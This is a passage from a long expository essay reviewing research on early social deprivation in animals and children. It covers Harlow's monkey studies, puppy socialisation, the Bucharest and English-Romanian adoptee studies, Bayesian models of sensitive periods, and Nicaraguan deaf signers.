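In the monkey experiments, isolation removed almost every social experience at once. Freedman, King and Elliot (1961), in *Critical period in the social development of dogs*, removed only contact with people. They raised puppies with their mothers and littermates in fenced one-acre fields, then took most of them indoors at different ages for a week of play with a person before returning them to the field. CattleDog Publishing's *Puppy Behavior* reports that the puppies came from five litters of cocker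 spaniels and three of beagles. Twenty-nine puppies spent a week indoors, and five stayed in the field as controls.

After five weeks of age, the puppies became increasingly likely to withdraw from people. Those not socialised before fourteen weeks withdrew so strongly that the researchers could not establish a normal relationship with them. *Why you need to socialize your puppy* (2016) quotes the researchers' conclusion that puppies were most receptive in the seventh week. The researchers placed the start of the critical period at two and a half weeks and its end between nine and thirteen weeks.

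This experiment is good evidence that timing matters, but it had only five controls, so it is weaker evidence that the period ends completely. The Merck Veterinary Manual now describes these stages as sensitive periods whose timing varies with genes and environment. Fear could also explain why the period ends. An older puppy that runs from a stranger has little chance to learn that people are pleasant, even if it could still become attached to one.

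Dogs that had been kept in partial isolation from 4 to 16 weeks of age made little social contact and rarely handled objects, and John Fuller thought that fear explained this too. Fox and Stelzner (1966), in *Behavioural Effects of Differential Early Experience in the Dog*, summarise his view that the dogs had reacted to their release with overwhelming fear. If he was right, they recovered slowly because a rigid habit of avoidance took a long time to fade, not because they were slow to learn new behaviour.

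Fox and Stelzner isolated six puppies for one week, starting at four weeks of age. Afterwards, the puppies often left a group at play to chase their own tails or inspect a toy, and they often crouched fearfully when a person was near. They made almost no distress calls, even when alone in a strange arena, but their hearts were racing and their brain recordings showed extreme arousal.

### Was the motive missing or blocked?

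A monkey with no social motive should be about equally uninterested in every companion, whereas one held back by fear should behave differently depending on how threatening the companion is. *A Behavioral Taxonomy of Loneliness in Humans and Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Capitanio, Hawkley and colleagues, 2014) drew a similar distinction in ordinary rhesus monkeys. It separated unsociable animals that made tentative approaches to certain kinds of partner from those that interacted little with anyone, and suggested that the tentative ones were lonely.

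The isolated monkeys' behaviour depended on their companions. Monkeys isolated for six months played with each other but avoided the normal monkeys that attacked them. The adult female that Strongin and colleagues studied groomed infants but fled from adults in a panic. Both observations fit a blocked social motive better than a missing one.

Young male rhesus monkeys usually wrestle, while females prefer to chase each other. Harlow and Suomi's male isolates had only female companions, but by the end they mostly played like males. They could not have learned this simply by copying the females, so some disposition towards male play had apparently survived six months without company.

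A drug trial gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. McKinney and colleagues gave the antipsychotic chlorpromazine to four monkeys that had spent their first year in partial isolation and had also undergone traumatic restraint. Within four to eight weeks, the monkeys huddled and clutched themselves less, and some began to play or explore socially. A drug cannot teach a monkey how to play, so chlorpromazine may have released a motive that was already there. But McKinney and colleagues did not know whether it worked by reducing fear or in some other way.

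The weakness in all this evidence is that the animals had some contact before they became sociable. A week with a gentle companion could remove an isolate's fear, but it could also create the desire for company. Harlow's first experiment makes the second explanation quite plausible, because infants preferred the cloth mother only after living with one. Recovery shows that a monkey can come to want company, but not whether it already did when it left the chamber.

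Missing skill probably explains some of the other failures. Harlow's group put 15 male and 15 female monkeys that had lost their mothers at birth on an island in a zoo, hoping they would breed. They tried to mate, but so ineptly that none succeeded. They apparently had some sexual motive but did not know how to mate. A general slowness to learn is a less likely cause, since monkeys raised in isolation do about as well as normal monkeys on all but complex learning tasks.

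The abusive mothers are a more likely case of a missing value. An infant is not much of a threat, and normal mothers rush to pick up an infant that cries. Some isolated mothers didn't respond at all, and began to care for an infant only after months of forced contact. But a monkey that nobody has touched might find even an infant's grip frightening, so we can't rule out fear here either.

Dogs may be another case of a missing value. Ronald Melzack and T. H. Scott found in 1957 that dogs raised in restricted conditions did not properly avoid painful things. Too much fear would have made them avoid those things more. But the dogs may not have perceived the pain normally, in which case they lacked an ability rather than a value.

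Harlow's box with a door would have been a good test for isolates just out of the chamber, because looking at another monkey is safer than meeting it. Harlow and Suomi do not report trying this. On the evidence so far, a blocked motive better explains why the six-month isolates failed to play, but this is much less clear for maternal care.

### Darkness, confinement and release

Isolation changed more than an animal's company, and any of these other changes might have caused the damage. The animal's senses could have deteriorated, or the shock of leaving a nearly empty chamber could have overwhelmed it. McKinney and colleagues rejected shock as the explanation for monkeys because experimenters had let some isolates get used to the test situation while still in isolation, and these animals were about as incompetent as the rest. But they were still not used to other monkeys, which may have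 been the most frightening part of release.

Sensory deprivation cannot be the whole explanation for the monkeys, because those in partial isolation could see and hear other monkeys and still became severely disturbed. That explanation is harder to rule out for Fox and Stelzner's puppies, because the isolated puppies lived in a quiet, darkened room, while control puppies with about as much human contact lived in the ordinary animal house.

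Confinement is a more serious problem, because some of what looks like the effect of missing company may be the effect of a harsh enclosure. McKinney and colleagues kept four monkeys aged 6 to 13 months in a steel trough with sloping sides for 30 days. Afterwards the monkeys rocked and huddled far more and explored far less, and the two followed for almost a year recovered little. Total isolation does its worst damage when it starts at birth and lasts at least six months, yet the trough produced similar behaviour in older animals within a month.

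But harsh treatment did not always produce a disturbed monkey. Before the isolation studies, Harlow's group had tried to make infant monkeys mentally ill with cloth mothers that blasted them with air, shook them violently or pushed out brass spikes. The infants clung more tightly, or waited for the spikes to retract and came back, and the researchers saw no lasting disorder. When the British psychiatrist John Bowlby visited, he pointed out that the many monkeys living alone in the laboratory's ordinary wire cages were already disturbed. At least in this laboratory, having no companion was apparently worse for a monkey than having a cloth mother that hurt it.

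### Monkeys raised with other infants

Later researchers mostly studied a milder deprivation, in which infants grow up with other infants but without their mothers. McKinney and colleagues thought that every method of rearing except isolation could produce a socially normal monkey. Larger studies with other measures give more cause for concern. Conti, Hansman and colleagues analysed the health records of 231 monkeys in *Primate Evidence on the Late Health Effects of Early Life Adversity* (2012). Experimenters had randomly assigned the monkeys from birth to live with their mothers, with peers, or with a surrogate and peers. Those raised without mothers had lasting health problems, which a normal social life later on did not reverse.

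This is much stronger evidence than the isolation experiments because it comes from a large sample with random assignment, but health records are little guide to what a monkey seeks or avoids. *Abnormality of anxious behaviors and functional connectivity* is more relevant to values because it compares anxious behaviour in 14 peer-reared and 11 mother-reared monkeys. But the mother-reared monkeys also lived with an adult male and several other adult females, so something other than the lack of a mother could have made the peer-reared monkeys anxious.

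### Ethical objections

Harlow chose monkeys because their early development resembles that of children. This resemblance also makes the experiments hard to justify, since deliberately causing a monkey distress is worse the more that distress is like a child's. The steel trough, which Harlow's group called the "pit of despair", and the device for forced mating drew particular criticism. According to the review of early adverse rearing, ethical rules would most likely forbid such extreme procedures.

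Other critics objected to the whole line of research. The American Anti-Vivisection Society's *Maternal Deprivation Report* questioned the use of animals as models in psychology and complained that the work gained major new support when Suomi became director of a government primate facility. Researchers have largely stopped using total isolation, but Scientific American's *Cruel Experiments on Infant Monkeys Still Happen All the Time* argues that they have continued to separate infants from their mothers, causing profound and unnecessary suffering.

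## What early deprivation did and did not do to children

Researchers cannot take companions away from children to see what happens, as Harlow's group did with monkeys, so for a long time much of the human evidence came from a few children who had been abandoned or locked away. Better evidence became available after 1989, when Romania's communist government fell and left tens of thousands of children in institutions. Researchers have followed two groups of these children into adulthood and learned a good deal about intelligence and attachment, but much less about values.

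### Genie and other single cases

In 1970 welfare workers in California found a 13-year-old girl, now known as Genie, whose father had kept her in a bedroom since before she was two, usually tied to a chair or a bed. She could hardly speak. She later learned many words but never mastered ordinary grammar, and textbooks often present her case as evidence of a critical period for language.

Genie's case is weak evidence for this. Her father beat her for making noise and she was badly underfed, so she had lacked much more than speech. Even before he confined her, he believed she was intellectually disabled. If he was right, the disability may have been a cause of her isolation rather than a result. A similar problem affects the case of Victor, a boy of about twelve who emerged from the woods in southern France around 1800. The physician Philippe Pinel thought Victor was intellectually disabled.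 If so, his parents may have abandoned him for that reason.

Neither child can be compared with a similar child who had a normal upbringing. Famous cases are also unlikely to be typical, because a neglected child who recovered quickly would attract less attention.

### The Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided most of these problems. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* reports that the researchers screened 187 young children in six institutions and excluded 51 with medical conditions that severely affect development. The remaining 136 were 6 to 31 months old, and their parents had abandoned them at birth or soon afterwards. The researchers drew the children's identifiers from a hat, assigning 68 to foster care and 68 to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution.

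Bucharest had very little foster care at the time, so the researchers recruited 56 families and paid for the programme themselves. Social workers supported the foster parents and encouraged them to commit psychologically to the child. The children were about 22 months old on average when they were assigned. The trial ended when they reached 54 months, and the Romanian government took over. Ethicists have debated the project at length. The researchers did not keep any child in an institution solely for the study, and the child protection authorities made all decisions about later placements.

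Without random assignment, families might have taken in the healthiest or most appealing children, who might have done better anyway. Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues (2018), in *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, also point out that children of depressed mothers respond differently to rewards, and that this link could be genetic. Some apparent effects of an institution might therefore be inherited from the parents who left their children there. Random assignment leaves such differences between the two groups to chance.

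The project also followed 72 children of the same age who had always lived with their families, according to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*. These children were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the others in heredity, nutrition or care before birth.

All 136 children in the trial had already lived in an institution, so random assignment determined only how soon they had a chance to leave. All but 13 of the care-as-usual children had joined a family by the age of 18. The researchers still compared the children by their original assignment, which keeps the comparison fair but probably underestimates the benefit of growing up in a family rather than an institution.

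### What foster care changed

The comprehensive analysis combined 7,088 scores from children between the ages of 30 months and 16 to 18 years. The table gives the difference between the foster care and care-as-usual groups in standard deviations. For symptoms, a negative number means the foster care group had fewer.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | +0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
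| Physical growth | +0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Brain electrical activity (alpha power) | +0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |
| Reactive attachment disorder | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| Disinhibited social engagement | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
| Internalising problems, such as anxiety | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
| Externalising problems, such as aggression | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.15 |

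Children with reactive attachment disorder rarely seek comfort or respond to it when they are upset. Children with disinhibited social engagement approach strangers with little hesitation. Foster care reduced the symptoms of both, but it had no clear overall effect on ADHD symptoms or alpha power. Its effect on externalising problems was close to zero in early childhood and appeared only in adolescence. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports another benefit at age 16.

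The attachment results depend on interviews with the children's caregivers. Foster parents may describe a child more favourably than institution staff would, which could exaggerate the two largest effects on symptoms.

IQ tests avoid this bias. Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested 95 of the participants at 18. The average IQ was 73 in the foster care group and 65 in the care-as-usual group, an estimated difference of 9 points, though the data are consistent with a true difference of about 1 to 17 points. The comparison group that had never lived in an institution averaged 95, so foster care closed less than a third of the gap.

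Humphreys and colleagues also tried to identify which part of foster care had raised IQ. The quality of caregiving in early childhood statistically accounted for about half of the effect, and attachment security at 42 months for about 70%. Height, weight and three other possible explanations did not account for it. This suggests the most important missing input was a relationship with a caregiver. But the researchers did not assign caregiving quality at random, and brighter children may get more attention from adults. They also could not rule out better food or schools.

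The most recent results concern practical skills. Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, summarises "Adaptive Functioning at Age 18 Years Following Severe Early Deprivation", a paper by Megan Hare and colleagues in *Developmental Psychology*. The study measured communication, socialisation and daily living skills, according to a conference programme, SRCD's *Effects of Early Adversity Last Into Young Adulthood*. At nearly 19, the 47 participants from the foster care group functioned on average like people aged 15.2, and the 46 from the care-as-usual group like people aged 12.5. Both groups were well behind people who had never lived in an institution. Caregiving quality again helped to explain the difference between the groups, this time at ages 12 and 16.

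### Romanian children in British families

The English and Romanian Adoptees study, which the psychiatrist Michael Rutter started, followed children whose circumstances changed more completely. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) describes 165 children who came from Romania to adoptive families in Britain between the ages of two weeks and 43 months. Most had lived in institutions with very poor hygiene, too little food and little personal attention. The researchers compared them with 52 British adoptees who had not been deprived in this way, and assessed everyone at 6, 11 and 15 and again in their early twenties.

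The time these children spent in institutions varied much as it would have under random assignment. *Do natural experiments have an important future* explains that they had entered very early and that almost none left before the government fell. How long a child stayed therefore depended mainly on the child's age in 1989, not on how promising the child seemed. One remaining bias would make deprivation look less harmful than it was. By some estimates, 40% of the children in these institutions died each winter, so those who survived longest may have been unusually resilient.

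Children who had spent less than six months in an institution were mostly indistinguishable from the British adoptees. Those who had spent longer had more autism-like symptoms, more disinhibited social engagement, and more inattention and overactivity, and these differences lasted into adulthood. In this group, emotional problems were no more common than usual at age 6 but much more common by the early twenties. About 36% of the group were unemployed as young adults, compared with 14% of the British adoptees.

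The six-month threshold is approximate. The researchers divided the children at six months because earlier analyses had shown a sharp rise in problems among those deprived for 6 to 12 months. That rise does not mean that the seventh month is especially harmful. The low-deprivation group also included 21 children who had come directly from Romanian homes and may never have lived in an institution.

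Long deprivation made problems much more likely, but fifteen of the adoptees with more than six months of it, about a fifth, had none of the measured problems at any age. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues suspect that genetic differences helped protect them, but the evidence for this is preliminary. The affected adoptees rarely had the same combination of problems as one another.

The most surprising recovery was in intelligence. At age 6, many of the children with long deprivation had an IQ below 80, but by adulthood such scores were no more common among them than among the British adoptees. The Bucharest participants did much worse. One likely reason is that the Romanian adoptees had left Romania younger. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* reports that they had experienced an average of 12.5 months of deprivation.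 They also had more stable homes, since only one adoption broke down, whereas 57% of the Bucharest foster children had left their original foster family by late adolescence.

The recovery was probably also less complete than the cut-off of 80 suggests, because someone who scores 85 instead of 100 counts as unimpaired. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* compared brain scans of 67 Romanian and 21 British adoptees in their twenties. According to *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?*, the Romanian adoptees still had a lower average IQ and more ADHD symptoms, and the differences in brain structure partly explained both. *A Prospective Study of the Impact of Severe Childhood Deprivation* found that they also had less white matter, the tissue that connects brain regions, although its fine structure appeared normal.

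### Friendliness towards strangers

Of the outcomes both studies measured, disinhibited social engagement is the closest to a value, because it concerns whom a child seeks out. Young children usually prefer a few familiar adults, especially when upset. This preference may depend on adults staying long enough to become familiar, but institution staff work in shifts.

Joining a family late seems to repair children's attachment to a parent better than their caution with strangers. In Bucharest, foster care reduced the symptoms of reactive attachment disorder significantly more than those of disinhibited social engagement. Many of the children adopted by the British families remained too friendly with strangers for years, some into their twenties.

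It is harder to tell whether these children lack a preference or a skill. The researchers in Britain asked parents whether the child was too friendly, intrusive or unaware of social boundaries. A child who is unaware of a boundary may not understand it. A better test of preference would be to offer an upset child a choice between a parent and a stranger in several settings.

Being too friendly with strangers is also distinct from indifference to people. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 20 children with attachment problems. All 15 who had both attachment disorders showed a marked lack of guilt or concern for others, but none of the five with only disinhibited social engagement did. Five children are too few to settle the matter, and the adoptee study suggests the two are linked, because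 among adoptees with long deprivation, those still disinhibited as adults also scored higher for callousness.

### Concern for other people

Psychologists call a lack of guilt, empathy and concern for others *callous-unemotional traits*. *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) measured these traits in 95 of the Bucharest children when they were nearly 13. Children who had lived in institutions scored higher than those who had not. Among boys, the foster care group scored lower than the care-as-usual group. It seemed to matter how caregivers had responded when a boy was distressed, but not how warm they were.

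This is the best evidence that a particular missing input affects how much a child cares about others, but it is fragile. Pasalich and colleagues report that the average scores of the two randomised groups did not differ significantly when boys and girls were analysed together. However, children in care as usual were about seven times as likely as those in the other group to score above a high cut-off. An effect that depends on the child's sex or the choice of cut-off is more likely to be a coincidence than one that appears in the whole sample.

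The adoptee study gives mixed results too. At 15, the adoptees scored above the suggested cut-off for callous-unemotional traits when their parents filled in the questionnaire, but not when they filled it in themselves. Scores also did not increase with time spent in an institution. We might expect them to if the institutions had caused the traits, unless the damage levels off after a certain point.

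Some researchers have observed children directly instead of asking adults about them. Kochukhova, Dyagileva and colleagues (2021), in *Better Language — Faster Helper*, tested 49 toddlers from an institution in Crimea and 49 who lived with their families. An experimenter dropped a spoon into a box, where only the child could easily reach it, and pretended to struggle. Ten of the institution children and two of the others never handed it back. Once the researchers took language ability into account, living in an institution no longer predicted who helped.

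Kochukhova and colleagues concluded that institutional care itself was not related to helping. But institutional care may have held back the children's language, and if so, adjusting for language would hide part of the effect of care on helping. The experiment does show that most of the institution children were willing to help. Thirty-nine of the 49 returned the spoon, about as quickly as the children from families did.

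A smaller study found a difference in cooperation. Cuadros, Escobar-Falla and colleagues (2026), in *Role of Institutionalization in Interoception, Emotion Regulation, and Prosocial Behavior*, asked 51 preschoolers in Colombia to catch toy animals together with an experimenter, using two connected fishing rods. Children in state care scored 3.9 on average, and the others scored 5.6. The game requires coordination as well as willingness, so a low score does not necessarily mean a child cared less about cooperating. The two groups were about equally willing to wait for three stickers instead of taking one immediately.

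Poor understanding of other people can also look like a lack of concern for them. *False belief and emotion understanding in post-institutionalized children* found that children adopted from institutions were worse than children living with their birth parents at recognising that someone else could hold a false belief. A child who misjudges what others know may hurt or ignore them by accident.

None of these studies had children judge whether an action was right or wrong. The evidence on concern for others comes mostly from questionnaires and a few short games, and the games were not part of the randomised trial.

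### Rewards and trust

Sheridan and colleagues tested how the Bucharest children responded to rewards at age 12. In each round of a computer game, the children learned how many stars they could win and then had to respond quickly to hit a piñata. Most children were more accurate when they could win four stars than when they could win none. Children in the care-as-usual group improved less, while the foster care group did as well as children who had never lived in an institution.

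This result may reflect a full recovery of one value, or it may reflect a difference in learning. The care-as-usual group was also worse at picking up a hidden pattern in a sequence of key presses, so these children may have wanted the stars as much as anyone but been slower to learn what would earn them. Sheridan and colleagues treat both results as problems of learning.

The recovery also did not clearly extend to everyday life. At 12, the two randomised groups had similar levels of depression and relationships with other children, and both did worse than the comparison group. Sheridan and colleagues calculated that foster care had reduced depression indirectly, by improving the response to reward, but this is weak evidence because foster care made no detectable difference to depression overall.

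Results from other groups are about evenly divided. *How adverse childhood experiences get under the skin* found a weaker response to reward in 14 of 28 behavioural studies of people with adverse childhoods. Brain scans of 12 Romanian adoptees showed less activity in a reward-related region than scans of a comparison group when they expected to win money. But *Childhood maltreatment, latent vulnerability and the shift to preventative psychiatry* warns that the two groups differed in other ways, so early experience may not have caused the lower activity.

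A game about trust comes closer to measuring a social value. *To trust or not to trust* (2017) describes an experiment with 53 young people adopted from institutions, most by about the age of one, and 33 raised in their birth families. Their average age was about 13. In some rounds they could share coins with an anonymous peer, who might or might not return a larger number. In others they could put the coins into a computer lottery with the same odds.

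The young people from birth families shared more with peers than they put into the lottery, and tended to go on sharing when peers gave nothing back. The adoptees shared less with peers than they put into the lottery, especially if they had been adopted after their first birthday, and they adjusted quickly to how the peers behaved. The lottery carried the same risk, so a general dislike of risk cannot explain the difference.

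The adoptees may have cared less about sharing, or they may have expected strangers to cheat them, which is a belief rather than a value. Telling all the players in advance how often each peer would return the coins could help separate these explanations. The adoptees adjusted quickly, which suggests that expectations mattered, but those expectations may have come from a lasting disposition to distrust people.

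### Age at rescue or total time deprived

Children who left institutions earlier usually did better. This may be because they left while a sensitive period was still open, or simply because they had been through less deprivation. These explanations are hard to separate in the Romanian studies, as Sonuga-Barke and colleagues acknowledge, because most of the children had entered institutions soon after birth. A child who left at 24 months had been there for about 24 months. Separating the explanations would require comparing children who entered at different ages and stayed for the same length of time.

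The first Bucharest results suggested a sensitive period. *Cognitive recovery in socially deprived young children* (2007) reported that, by 42 and 54 months of age, foster care had helped intelligence most in the children placed youngest. At age 18, each month of delay in placement was still associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower, although this result was borderline statistically significant.

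Across the whole range of cognitive, physical and brain measures, however, the advantage of early placement faded as the children grew up, and by 16 it was no longer clear that any remained. The stability of the placement mattered more as they got older. It made no detectable difference in early childhood, but adolescents who still lived with their original foster family scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than those who had left it, and had fewer psychiatric symptoms.

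If a critical period had closed during the second year, the children placed after it should have stayed behind. The fading advantage of earlier placement therefore makes it more likely that the effects of care add up over childhood, which is how Humphreys and colleagues interpret the IQ results. But all the foster children were placed by 33 months, which may have been before a later critical period ended. The role of stable placement is also hard to interpret, because a child with a low IQ or difficult behaviour may be more likely to lose a placement.

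The adoptees who left institutions before six months had missed much of the normal care of early infancy, yet nearly all their later results were normal. So for the outcomes Sonuga-Barke and colleagues measured, care in the first few months cannot be indispensable in the way early vision is for a kitten. Either the most sensitive period comes later, or children can make up for a short loss.

The evidence on whether timing matters for values is inconsistent. Children who had spent more of their lives in institutions responded less to rewards, and children adopted later were the least willing to share in the trust game. But callous-unemotional traits had no detectable relationship to time in an institution. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* points out that most studies of institutions cannot test for critical periods directly, because researchers cannot randomly assign children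 to deprivation.

### Deprivation or threat

If Sheridan and McLaughlin are right to distinguish deprivation from threat, a child who lacks attention and stimulation should mainly have trouble with learning and thinking, while a child who lives with violence should mainly have trouble with fear and emotion. The low IQs in Bucharest and the difficulty with hidden patterns fit the first half of this prediction. The weaker response to rewards fits less well, because researchers have also found it in abused children.

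Concern for others may depend more on threat than the Romanian studies suggest. Pasalich and colleagues describe a theory that some children become callous because they learn to switch off their emotions after abuse. In one study of young Canadian women who had been in foster care, those with high psychopathic traits were more likely to have had abusive fathers. Neglect predicted low psychopathic traits, the reverse of what we would expect if deprivation were the main cause. However, the study was not an experiment, and the researchers examined 331 possible influences, so some of the patterns may be due to chance.

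The Bucharest trial cannot settle this either. Random assignment shows that moving children from institutions to foster families made a difference, but not which part of the move was responsible. The move gave children a caregiver who responded to distress, and it may also have taken them away from rough treatment by staff or other children.

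## Three explanations of what a deprived learner becomes

Young people adopted from institutions shared fewer coins with strangers than other young people did. The institutions may have prevented some normal part of their development. Or perhaps nothing had gone wrong, and their caution was a reasonable response to a childhood in which they could rely on few people. Researchers have offered both kinds of explanation for the effects of deprivation. Mathematical models of development suggest a third explanation, that a learner without evidence keeps the assumptions it was born with.

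### Damage, default or strategy

The simplest explanation is that the design relies on an input to build something, the input never comes, and the result has no function. Models of "toxic stress" are broadly of this kind. As *What is the expected human childhood?* explains, they assume that human stress responses evolved to deal with brief dangers, and that chronic adversity therefore disrupts them.

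On the default account, a learner inherits a starting assumption about its world, based on the conditions its ancestors usually faced. Experience corrects this assumption, and without experience the learner develops as if the assumption were true.

On the strategy account, a missing input is a sign that the world is harsh, and the learner switches to a way of living that suits such a world. In 1991 Jay Belsky, Laurence Steinberg and Patricia Draper argued that children adjust their development to early conditions in roughly this way. For example, having children young may be an advantage in a dangerous world. Bruce Ellis and Marco Del Giudice have since argued that many effects of childhood stress are adaptations rather than damage. Biologists use the term *predictive adaptive response* for development that prepares an animal for conditions it has yet to meet. *Impaired Perinatal Growth and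 Longevity* points out that such a response can still do harm if the later conditions turn out differently.

An experiment could in principle separate the three accounts. Researchers would raise matched animals with and without an input, then release some of each group into a benign environment and some into a harsh one. If construction had failed, the deprived animals should do worse than the others in both environments. If they had switched strategy, they should do worse in the benign environment but better in the harsh one. If they had kept a default, they should do well in whichever environment resembled their ancestors'.

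*Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* (Frankenhuis and Walasek, 2019) describes a similar study of field crickets. When mothers met a predatory spider before laying their eggs, their offspring developed defensive behaviour that helped them survive around such spiders. This is good evidence for a strategy, but the signal was the presence of a spider rather than the absence of something the crickets needed.

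We have no such experiment for children, but we can look at the pattern of their problems. A strategy should produce fairly consistent changes, whereas the affected Romanian adoptees rarely had the same combination of problems. This variation fits failed construction better, although children with different genes might also carry out the same strategy differently.

### A learner with a starting assumption

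In Willem Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan's model, an animal gradually builds its adult form while learning what kind of world it lives in. In the original version, summarised in *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, the animal must choose at each step between gathering information and building. In *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2021), it can do both.

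The world in this model is either kind or harsh and does not change while the animal grows up. The animal begins with a prior, an inherited estimate of how likely each kind of world is. Development takes 20 steps. At each step, the animal receives a cue, updates its estimate, and then either adds one unit of development suited to a kind or a harsh world, or waits. It can later switch to the other kind of unit but cannot undo what it has built. At the end, units that match the world increase its reproductive success, and mismatched units reduce it. The animal doesn't need conscious beliefs for this, just as a kitten doesn't need them to "expect" light.

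Suppose the prior for a kind world is 0.7 and each cue is 80% reliable, meaning that a kind cue appears with probability 0.8 in a kind world and 0.2 in a harsh one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds:

odds after the cue = odds before × P(cue | kind world) ÷ P(cue | harsh world)

The odds of a kind world start at 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. Each kind cue multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. After two kind cues the odds are about 37, which is a probability of 0.97. Two harsh cues would lower the probability to 0.13. With no cues, it stays at 0.7.

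The animal must still decide what to build. In the version of the model where a matched unit of development adds as much success as a mismatched unit removes, each unit built for a kind world is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. A deprived animal should therefore build for a kind world at all 20 steps. It gains 20 units of success if the world is kind and loses 20 if it is harsh, for an average gain of 8.

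By the end, this animal would look exactly like one that had received a kind cue at every step. The difference would show only if harsh cues arrived while the animals were still developing. For instance, a single harsh cue after two steps would lower the deprived animal's estimate to 0.37, and it would start building for a harsh world. An animal that had received two kind cues would need three harsh ones to do the same. The default account therefore predicts that a deprived learner can seem normal while being unusually easy to influence.

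Some evidence supports this. Frankenhuis and Walasek report that young zebra finches remain able to learn songs for longer if they have no adult to copy, and that continuous white noise delays the specialisation of hearing in rat pups. The kittens that stayed sensitive after months in darkness are a similar case. But in humans, deprivation can also speed up the loss of synapses, which the default account does not predict.

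These models also predict that evidence should change a learner more when it contradicts the learner's prior than when it agrees. Biologists have tested this on something close to a value: how strongly the fruity smell of ethyl acetate attracts fruit fly larvae, which varies among them. After training that paired the smell with something unpleasant, larvae that initially liked it changed their behaviour more than those that initially disliked it. This matches the prediction, although larvae that already avoided the smell may simply have had less room to avoid it more.

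Having meaningless cues is also different from having none, unless the learner can tell that the cues are meaningless. Walasek and colleagues simulate deprivation by making kind and harsh cues equally likely, so that they carry no information, and Frankenhuis and Walasek treat this as equivalent to having no cues. But if learners still treat the cues as 80% reliable, then after two cues a quarter of them will have an estimate of 0.97 and another quarter an estimate of 0.13. These learners become confident without evidence, which is one way that deprivation might lead to substitution instead of a default.

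### When silence is a signal

In this example, missing cues left the estimate at 0.7 because they were equally likely in both worlds. Suppose instead that an animal receives no cue in 20% of steps in a kind world, perhaps because its mother is usually nearby, but in 60% of steps in a harsh one. Each step without a cue now multiplies the odds of a kind world by 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third. The estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.44 after one such step and to 0.21 after two. The animal should start building for a harsh world after the first missing cue, even though nothing bad has happened to it.

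The default and strategy accounts can therefore describe the same kind of learner. How it should respond to a missing input depends on how often its ancestors lacked that input and what their environment was like when they did. Frankenhuis and Walasek give the example of soapberry bugs. In Oklahoma, storms kill the bugs at random, so the ratio of males to females varies, and males guard their mates more closely when they have many rivals. In Florida the ratio is stable, and Florida males guard their mates to the same degree even when experimenters change the number of rivals, because they never evolved a way to respond.

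Failed construction is the likely result when an input was practically never missing. No ancestor went without it in either kind of world, so the ratio in the calculation would be zero divided by zero. *Developmental plasticity* makes a similar but more general argument that organisms can evolve useful responses only to conditions they have met repeatedly. Kittens, for example, presumably never evolved a response to having their eyelids sewn shut for months. Frankenhuis and Walasek acknowledge that all the models of sensitive periods they know of deal with environments that vary. They see a clear need for models of brain systems that rely on constant inputs, which include many of the best-studied expected inputs.

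### Deaf children who made a language

Children who have no usable language to learn can create one together, so a missing input does not always leave a hole. Most deaf children in Nicaragua used to grow up in hearing families that did not sign. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, describe how a newly expanded centre for special education in Managua brought many of them together in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They had no existing sign language to learn, so they began to create one by communicating with each other. Younger children who entered the school later learned it from them and developed it further.

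Even deaf people who have never joined a signing community create part of a language. Gagne and Coppola call them homesigners, because each has developed a system of gestures to use with family and friends. These systems have some of the structure of ordinary languages, such as a consistent way of treating the subject of a sentence. But relatives never fully share the system, and they use it only with the deaf person. It seems that one child can begin to rebuild language alone, but only a group can complete it. The children did have some material to work with, since they had watched hearing people gesture all their lives.

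Recovery was less complete in a related ability, understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Scientific American describes a test in which deaf adults looked at pictures of two boys putting a toy under a bed. One boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. Someone who understands false beliefs will expect the first boy to look under the bed when he returns. Most children can do this by about age four.

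Pyers and Senghas, in *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), gave a false-belief test to adults who had learned the early form of Nicaraguan Sign Language as children, and to adolescents who had learned a later form. The adults used few signs for mental states such as thinking or knowing, and failed the test despite many years of social experience. Over the next two years, some of them learned more of these signs and then began to pass. The adults were not assigned to learn the signs, so something else, such as more time with younger signers, could have improved both their vocabulary and their test results.

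Gagne and Coppola compared four homesigners, aged 26 to 35, with six people from the first group of Managua signers and up to eight hearing Spanish speakers who had hardly been to school. The homesigners could say what another person saw from the opposite side of a table. They did as well as the others at imagining an object from a different angle and remembering a photograph that no longer matched the scene, but worse on false-belief tests. The hearing group had about as little schooling, so a lack of education alone can't explain the difference. But the groups were very small, and not everyone in the other two passed.

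Poor understanding of the instructions is also an unlikely explanation. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* notes that deaf children with delayed language fall behind even on tests that require very little language.

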